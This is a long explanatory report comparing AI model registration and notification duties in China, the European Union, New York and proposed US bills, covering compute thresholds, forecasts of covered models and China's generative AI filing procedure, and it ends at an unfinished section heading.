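# Registration and notification duties for AI models: China, the European Union and the United States

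## What model registration duties are

A model registration duty is a legal obligation to notify a government body of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a service built on one, or the company behind it. China has had such duties since the early 2020s, the European Union has one for the most capable models, and New York State's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Members of the US Congress have proposed several national versions, but none has passed.

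The formal requirements are light. A company gives the government its name, an address and a contact, and in some places a description of the model, and the government compiles a list. The list's usefulness depends on which developers are missing from it. Developers with something to hide have the most reason not to register, and no one can tell from the list that they are missing.

### Models, weights and developers

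In these laws a model is, roughly, a very large mathematical function. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes a neural network with possibly trillions of nodes. Software turns the input, such as a question typed into a chatbot, into a sequence of numbers. The network adds and multiplies these numbers an enormous number of times, and the result becomes text again. The output depends on the model's weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains these as the numbers that set how strongly signals pass from one artificial neuron to the next.

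During training, a learning algorithm uses a huge amount of data to adjust the model's weights by trial and error until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most of the Western laws use it to identify models large enough to regulate.

A finished model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Lawyers have trouble with this because a fine-tuned model can be seen as either a new model or the old one with some of its numbers slightly changed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training run.

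The developer is the organisation that trains the model. In American law, a frontier model is usually a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under New York's law, a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. EU law instead uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. "Model registration" is a loose label, because New York will list companies and China's filing system lists services that the public can use.

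### Registration, licences, standards and testing agreements

Hadfield defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in a jurisdiction. The aim is what the political scientist James Scott called legibility. For example, rulers who wanted to tax land first needed maps showing who was responsible for each plot.

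A licence is permission from an authority, which can refuse applicants who don't satisfy it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national registries that Hadfield co-wrote, describes licensing as deciding who may carry on an activity, with a way to withdraw the product if its maker falls short. A current American example is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

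Mandatory safety standards govern how a developer works, including which hazards it tests for and how it protects the model's weights. Inspectors might not enforce them until after release, and a company could meet all of them without ever identifying itself to the government. McKernon and colleagues want neither licences nor standards in a registry, because safety testing for AI is still immature and a government that wrote binding requirements now would be enforcing rules whose effects it does not understand.

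The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department body, also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CSIS reports that an executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for early government access. Officials learn far more from running a model than from reading a form about it, but other companies are not required to sign such agreements. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to make testing compulsory above a compute threshold, which would go well beyond a registration duty.

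Some laws have features of both registration and licensing. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration duty, though it resembles a licence, because nothing in the section lets the regulator reject a complete statement. China's filing requirement is closer to licensing. A provider must first go through a security assessment, and Hadfield refers to the draft standard behind it as governing the "licensing" of models.

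Hadfield's own scheme also works at least partly like a licence. Nobody would need permission to start, but commercial customers would be penalised if they failed to check that a model was registered. A government could therefore halt a model's use quickly by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch".

### Why the duty does not depend on hardware

Much AI policy regulates AI through processors. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, and some proposals would have them track where the chips go. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, recommended tracking the data centres capable of producing frontier models and requiring their operators to check who rents large amounts of computing power. The strength of these measures is that they deal with physical things, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But officials write the rules around a particular kind of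 machine, and would have to rewrite them if developers moved to a different sort of processor or spread training over many small sites.

A registration duty applies to the model or the company, and in that sense does not depend on hardware. Even a compute threshold still works when chips change, because it counts operations regardless of which chip performs them. It works less well when training methods improve, because developers can then get the same ability from fewer operations. But a regulator that does not track hardware gives up the physical evidence it would provide. Model weights fit on a handful of drives and can cross a border without customs officers seeing them, and the main source of information about a model is the company the rule is meant to regulate.

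The two kinds of policy overlap somewhat. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive on models themselves, which cut off non-citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

### The case for a registry

McKernon and colleagues start from the premise that governments know about frontier models mostly what companies choose to tell them. Hadfield explains why this is worse than with earlier technologies. A researcher can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, but academic researchers cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model, and much of how companies made it is a trade secret.

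The first benefit McKernon and colleagues expect from registration is regulatory visibility. With entries from every developer, officials could track what models can do, forecast what the next ones might do, and share information quickly across borders in an emergency. The entries would need to be fairly detailed, and McKernon and colleagues list model size, training compute, the amount and origin of the training data, an outline of the architecture, security measures and the results of the developer's own tests.

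A registry also gives the authorities somebody to act against. When a company registers, it names an agent to receive the legal papers that begin a lawsuit or an enforcement action. A model registry would likewise give officials a named party to serve with papers over a dangerous or unlawful model.

These two benefits need quite different forms, and New York's statute shows how far apart they can be. Its disclosure statement covers the developer's identity, offices, major owners and contact people. That is nearly everything a process server could want and almost nothing about the technology, unless the regulator uses its power to ask for more. (Other parts of the same law make developers publish safety information.)

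McKernon and colleagues also see a registry as a base for later rules. A legislature that wanted to require incident reports or outside audits for certain models could refer to existing entries. Their last argument is that a government would have to hire staff able to read the filings, and would gain expertise that is now almost entirely in industry. Hadfield hopes the registry will be the "seed crystal" for whatever agencies later prove necessary. Of the four arguments, the one about expertise probably depends least on full compliance, since staff can learn a good deal from the filings of the five or six companies that would cooperate anyway.

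### Objections

McKernon and colleagues concede that demanding or frequent paperwork could slow developers, overwhelm the registry's staff and discourage companies from complying. They would limit the form to information that developers already hold, let developers group similar models into families, and ask for a check of each entry twice a year. The burden of registration alone seems to me a weak objection for small companies and a weaker one for large companies.

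Filling in a short form costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an earlier House draft, but those complaints concern audits and data-sharing.

The fear that registration will lead to heavier regulation is more serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a camp that would regulate only the uses of AI, to spare developers "burdensome licensing regimes". They would themselves regulate large developers instead of particular models, which leaves room for a register of companies like New York's. McKernon and colleagues deny that a registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they say it would make possible licensing, tiered access to models, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases,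 pauses in development. Lawmakers would have to approve each of these separately, though a registry would make them easier to adopt. Whether that counts against a registry depends on one's view of licensing.

The risk of leaks is the objection with the clearest trade-off, because a less detailed registry would expose less in a leak, but officials would also learn less from it. A detailed registry would hold trade secrets, hardware locations and test results that could help someone misuse a model. McKernon and colleagues would keep it confidential, apart from a public search page showing whether a given model is registered.

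Finally, developers have reasons not to report at all, such as avoiding further regulation. This can leave a registry incomplete even if every entry in it is accurate. McKernon and colleagues accept that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful if developers face no consequences for failing to report, and they propose fines and a duty on business customers to check registration.

### From the 2023 proposal to the 2026 bills

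*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) set out the idea in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed that developers confidentially disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of any model near or slightly above GPT-4's level. The weights and the data would stay with the company. Using an unregistered model would be unlawful. The proposal was moderate at the time, as OpenAI was advocating licences for powerful models.

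They also addressed the concern that some people would avoid registering. They wrote that most of those who comply will mean no harm, so a registry helps to expose those who don't register and deserve a closer look. This works only once somebody has noticed that they haven't registered.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not specify which tests to run. According to McKernon and colleagues, no existing model had reached the threshold as of September 2024. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, but CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later state bills to it.

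Hadfield's February 2026 paper called it "striking" that the United States, which registers cars, pesticides and medical devices, had no registration regime for AI. That changed within eight weeks, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act's disclosure duty falls on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They file with the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

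Two federal bills followed in July. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), borrows New York's disclosure statement almost item by item. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a registry of models and separately require providers to give the National Security Agency access to each model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Warner's package as the first federal mandate for such access.

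By December the debate in Congress had moved well beyond registration alone. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills, including the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden such laws, including New York's.

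The duties differ on almost every point, beginning with whether a company, a model or a service goes on the list.

| Regime | Who registers | What triggers it | When | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, in force | Provider of a generative AI service | Offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Before launch, after a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China; provincial office for an application that calls an already filed model |
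| European Union, in force | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Meeting the systemic-risk condition, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it | European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Beforehand, with renewal every two years | Department of Financial Services |
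| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 text | Large frontier developer | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | From one year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later, with yearly renewal | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Secure AI Development Act bill | Provider of a frontier model | Capabilities that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health | Before the model enters commerce | National Institute of Standards and Technology |

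## Deciding which models and developers must register

Every registration duty needs a trigger, a fact about a model or company that obliges someone to register. Lawmakers have used or proposed four kinds. China's trigger depends on the service a company offers, the European Union's depends mainly on training compute, and the one in Senator Warner's bill depends on what a model can do. New York's combines training compute with money. The choice of trigger affects how early developers can know that they must register and whether outsiders could notice that they haven't.

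### Services, capabilities and money

China's filing duty applies to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, however the developer trained the model. It therefore covers a small model inside a popular chatbot but not a much larger one that only runs a factory. Public services are also easy to find, since an official can compare an app store with the list of filed services. But a developer that trains a very capable model and offers it to nobody has no service to file.

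Warner's Secure AI Act would use capability to decide which models are covered. According to King & Spalding, it would cover a model, or a system combining several, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write and revise the tests. This approach comes closest to what legislators worry about, because it would cover a small, cheap model that was good at designing pathogens and exclude a huge one with no dangerous capabilities.

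Nobody knows whether a model meets the condition until someone has trained and tested it, and the developer is normally the first to test it. The words "could be modified" make the condition even harder to assess, because the developer must also guess what other people might do with the model. A company that tested carelessly could leave itself off the list in good faith. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) accepts that capability would be the more direct trigger, but explains that governments use compute as a proxy because they often learn what a system can do only after training or even release.

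Revenue is the easiest trigger to check because accountants and tax authorities already examine it. A revenue floor also spares small firms. However, a well-funded laboratory with no product may have almost no revenue, regardless of what it is training. A legislature could catch such a laboratory by counting development spending instead, but those accounts are often private, and a company can spread the spending across subsidiaries. New York's duty applies only to developers that meet both a revenue test and a compute test, so a developer can avoid it by staying below either threshold.

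### Counting operations

The compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in New York and the FRONTIER Act bill. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate where they stand. For an ordinary large language model the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (mostly the weights described earlier), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network does about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

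Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU threshold and below the American one, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission, but this model would not make it a frontier developer in New York. The example is realistic, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

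Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of such models, applies the Commission's method and counts only the active parameters. It reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest model, far below the EU line. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion of them per token would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is a tenth of the figure in the example above, even though the model has two and a half times as many parameters.

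The second method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is their top speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 20 million chip-hours to train, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks.

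Developers must also decide which computation to include. The European Commission generally counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. The estimate may be off by 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 could have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25.

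Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI labels its public estimates by reliability, from "confident" ones, accurate within a factor of three, to "speculative" ones that could be wrong by a factor of 30. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI can infer training compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, had used 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator that compared its register with such estimates would suspect some developers who had no duty to notify it and probably overlook others who did.

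### What happens when the hardware changes

Triggers based on service, capability or money would work the same way on any machine, and a compute threshold still works with ordinary improvements in chips. The European Commission counts all operations equally, although those with lower numerical precision take less work. The total is therefore a slightly inconsistent measure of work, but it still has a clear meaning on digital chips.

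A floating-point operation has a less clear meaning on machines other than digital chips. An analogue chip can multiply numbers by passing current through resistors, and a photonic one by passing light through optical components. Neither literally performs floating-point operations, but if a device multiplies two matrices, anyone can calculate how many multiplications a digital chip would have needed. The formula 6 × P × D already works this way because it doesn't refer to hardware. It would hold for as long as developers train neural networks on tokens in roughly today's way. The formula based on chips would fail sooner, because a photonic processor's speed in FLOP per second depends partly on convention. A legislature could solve much of this problem by specifying in the law that equivalent operations count.

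Neuromorphic chips are harder to fit into a FLOP threshold. They imitate nerve cells, sending brief pulses only when an input triggers them, so the amount of computation depends on the data. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) warns that FLOP thresholds may overlook powerful systems of this kind, and suggests measuring energy and time per token. Regulators could verify both, but these figures measure how efficiently a system runs, and it is hard to see how a regulator could use them to decide which models are powerful enough to register.

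There is no obvious conversion for quantum computers. A quantum computer could perform very few operations on a task, while an ordinary computer simulating it might need an enormous number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that researchers have explored the governance of quantum and optical machines less than that of neuromorphic ones. These problems are not urgent while developers train frontier models on digital chips.

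Software is the more immediate problem, because it changes how much ability a given number of operations produces. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in algorithms at around 400 percent a year. If that means a fivefold gain, an ability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, and the last figure is below both thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. The European Commission can revise the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

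Developers make "reasoning" models through reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned to predict text is rewarded for solving problems correctly. Ball argues that many thresholds written before this technique would have missed such models even though they were plainly at the frontier. This seems only partly right for the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which also counts the compute used in the extra training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably exceeded that threshold, since OpenAI probably built them on large models. Smaller versions, such as o3-mini, probably did not, so Ball's argument is stronger for them.

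A developer can also use more computing power when the model runs, for example by having it try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's repealed order imposed any duty based on this additional computing. As an illustration, it describes a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts.

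The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. This power makes the EU's trigger less dependent on one number, but it does little to make coverage complete, since the Commission can only designate models it knows about.

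### How many models would cross each threshold

A fixed threshold catches more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such thresholds will catch by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would multiply by about 4.1 each year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4 and 6.3). They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

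Next they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using patterns from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90 percent of it. The largest single run could take anywhere from 5 to 50 percent of a year's total. The simulation drew models at random until it had used up the compute for each size, and Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. These are the medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets, for all models released by each date:

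| Training compute above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, the real counts all fell inside its ranges. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 to about 80. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

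Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25, the newest from mid-2025. Another 22 were probably below the line, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. The mid-year count is consistent with a forecast of 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025, but it is weak evidence about 2026. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

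The number of entries in a register could be higher or lower than these figures. Some of the models are available only in China, so their developers would not have to notify the EU about them, while companies that heavily modify someone else's model might have to notify as well. The database also leaves out obscure models, and the forecast covers only released ones.

European governments have pressed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but as of April the Commission had not committed to a change. Kumar and Manning's median estimates put 77 models above the current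 threshold by the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. It would also worsen the problem posed by better algorithms, which calls for a lower threshold.

An alternative is a threshold that rises automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would make staffing a regulator much easier. But developers would have to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may keep secret. The threshold could also rise above a model that was dangerous last year and is still just as dangerous.

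The growth in numbers seems manageable for registration alone, since even 306 short notices spread over several years would not overwhelm a competent office. The safety duties that EU law attaches to the same threshold are a heavier burden, and a legislature could set a lower threshold for registration than for those duties.

### Registering companies instead of models

Ball would avoid much of this by regulating companies instead of models. Any threshold for models ends up covering smaller firms as the frontier advances. Developers also change their models almost weekly, and researchers are working on systems that would keep learning after release, so it may become unclear what counts as one model. Companies are more stable, and rules for them could also cover everything a developer builds, including models it doesn't release, along with its research practices and security.

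The European Commission's guidelines partly address the problem of constant updates by treating a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through all later changes by the same provider. A weekly update therefore doesn't create a new model to declare. This approach would work less well for a system that never stopped learning, since after a few years it might have little in common with the one described in the original notice.

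A company register also needs a rule for choosing which companies must register. New York's uses a compute threshold, so the uncertainties about counting operations apply to it too, and its revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory with no sales. A register based on development spending would avoid the need to count operations, but someone would have to verify the spending.

The larger drawback of registering companies rather than models is that officials learn less from the register. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar model running on a server cannot use a list of companies to check whether anybody declared it. A company register also leaves out new developers until they are big enough to have to register. Ball admits that smaller developers' practices will be hard for the state to see, and mainly wants to govern the frontier, where there are few firms. Belfield also cites the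 small number of frontier firms, in his case to defend compute thresholds. If only five to ten companies can afford the largest training runs, a threshold set at that level burdens very few companies.

It seems best to register both developers and models, with each company registering once and adding a line for each new model. This would take little extra work, and officials could compare the register with the models they find in use.

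### When the duty starts

The choice of trigger limits how early the duty can begin. A compute or spending trigger can apply before training starts, because a developer can estimate both in advance. A capability trigger can apply only once there is something to test, and a service trigger only once there is a service to launch.

The EU's duty can start earliest. The European Commission tells providers to estimate their training compute before the main run begins, because they have to plan and reserve the computing power anyway. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, they must keep monitoring the total in case later training pushes it above the threshold. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, says early notice is especially important for open-source models because it may be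 harder to make them comply after release.

An early notice contains less information because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it gives officials months to ask questions, and they would learn of a model even if the developer later delayed its release. Belfield would eventually go further, turning advance notice into a risk assessment before each frontier training run.

China's filing and Warner's registration both come after training and before public access. New York requires a company to have a statement on file before it develops a frontier model, but the statement covers the company, so a new training run alone doesn't require another. The FRONTIER Act bill would give a company at least 90 days after it first qualified to file its statement, so a new entrant might release its first frontier model before the statement was due.

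### Models that never leave the company

Developers also use some models only internally, for example to automate their own research. China does not require registration of these models, because they are not offered as a public service. Warner's registry would probably not cover them either, because the duty to register begins when a provider introduces a model into commerce.

It is disputed whether EU law covers models that a company uses only internally. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. However, the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. An unreleased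 model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might therefore qualify, while one that only helps with experiments probably would not. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

This uncertainty weakens the EU's early-notice requirement. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and says it has no plans to release it can argue that it is not yet a provider and doesn't have to notify anyone. It could then use the model internally for a year before deciding to release it.

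New York's law covers internal use most clearly, because it applies to large developers that develop or operate a frontier model in the state, whether or not they sell access to it. The FRONTIER Act bill has similar wording. But both would register developers rather than models, so a company could comply fully and still have an internal-only model that the regulator didn't know about.

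## Filing a generative AI service in China

China's filing duty applies to services offered to the public, so a company usually has a finished product and a launch date by the time it has to file. It then goes through two separate filing procedures, each with its own documents and filing number. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, oversees both.

### The algorithm filing and the generative AI filing

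The older procedure dates from March 2022, when China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. They cover the algorithms that rank search results, personalise news feeds and assign work to couriers. They also cover algorithms that generate content (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). If a service could shape opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file within ten working days of launching it. The provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it plans to publish. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to grant the filing and issue a number.

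The second procedure grew out of the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of the same kind of service to carry out a security assessment and complete the 2022 algorithm filing, according to the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The article doesn't mention a separate filing for generative AI. Sabio, a firm that sells help with the process, explains in its guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that the CAC nevertheless applies the article through a separate filing in practice.

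The algorithm filing covers how an algorithm works and what it is for, while the generative AI filing covers a model's training data and the content it produces. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, give the example of a product that combines a generative model, which needs a generative AI filing, with search and ranking algorithms, which need an algorithm filing. A simple chatbot may also need both filings, because the 2022 rules include generative algorithms.

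### Preparing the documents

Guangzhou's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*, divides the generative AI filing into six steps:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
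4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again, carries out its own technical review and issues a number.

The filing includes a form, a safety assessment report, the user agreement and the privacy policy. The company also submits its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labeling training data. According to Sabio, the company must also describe the model's architecture, version and computing resources, and any existing model it built on.

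The test accounts let officials try the product themselves. The Guangzhou bureau asks for some accounts with the company's added content controls switched on and others without them. A chatbot can seem safe only because a separate program blocks risky questions before they reach the model. Officials can compare the two kinds of account to see how the model behaves without that protection.

Sabio describes mismatches between the documents and the product as a common cause of delay. For example, the safety report may describe a control that is missing from the test version.

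### The safety tests

Companies test their models against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of these companies helped to draft it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations.

The checks begin before training. The company samples each source of data, such as a website or an open dataset, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples the data again after collecting it, and must filter all of it before training. The standard then sets these pass marks:

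| What the company tests | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in both checks |
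| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses anything near a sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other topics. The developer must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it weekly.

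These pass marks allow many failures. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 risky questions and still pass. If 2 percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens were unacceptable, 300 billion unacceptable tokens would remain in the data.

The developer also writes the questions. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 for each of 14 others. Those minimums add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870 and could pick easy ones. The standard also suggests improving the model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, so a high score may partly reflect practice on similar questions. The provincial office's own tests are better evidence because the developer doesn't control them.

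CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### What the tests leave out

The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern a model's output. Eight cover prohibited content, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine cover discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter most in fields such as medicine and finance.

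None of the 31 items mentions help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that resists human control. Western laws on frontier models mainly address these dangers. Some could still come under broader headings, since instructions for making a pathogen might count as content that endangers national security. But testing whether a model refuses a question does not show what it can do, so a developer could train the model to refuse such questions without ever measuring how much it knows about pathogens.

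The standard does cover some technical security. Developers must audit their software for vulnerabilities and inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. They must also keep their training systems separate from those that run the service. These measures help protect the model from attackers, but the regulator can't learn from them how capable it is.

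### Review, publication and the filing number

If the model fails the provincial review, the company revises its documents or changes the model in response to the provincial office's comments, then resubmits. If it passes, the office sends the file to the CAC in Beijing. According to the Guangzhou bureau, a company that fails the CAC's review has to file again.

The CAC publishes notices of successful filings, recently about every two months. Its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) added 133 services, for a total of 1,245. Once a product is live, the company must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users and competitors can then check the number against the public list.

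Developers keep changing their models after filing. Under the standard, they should assess a model again after an important update, and the 2022 rules require them to report changes to an algorithm filing within ten working days. But the CAC's notice lists only one change to a generative AI filing in September and October 2026. In *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 filing records, Qian finds that the records generally don't show model updates. The safety tests may therefore describe a model the company has since replaced.

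### When local registration is enough

Many companies build products on another company's model, such as a travel app that sends users' questions to a large developer's model and displays the answers. If that model already has a filing, the company offering the app needs only local registration with the CAC's provincial office. It doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report, and it receives a launch number to display in place of a filing number.

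The lighter procedure makes sense because officials have already examined the model. The app's provider still has to deal with matters such as privacy, complaints and unlawful use. An app that uses an unfiled foreign model generally can't use this procedure, according to Sabio.

The rules are less clear for a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged on its own servers. Sabio thinks this probably requires a full filing. Qian groups such companies with those that call another developer's model, and treats both as deploying a model rather than developing one. The CAC's wording covers applications that directly call a filed model through a programming interface "or other means", which could support either reading. Changing the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning, is much more likely to require a full filing.

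### How long it takes

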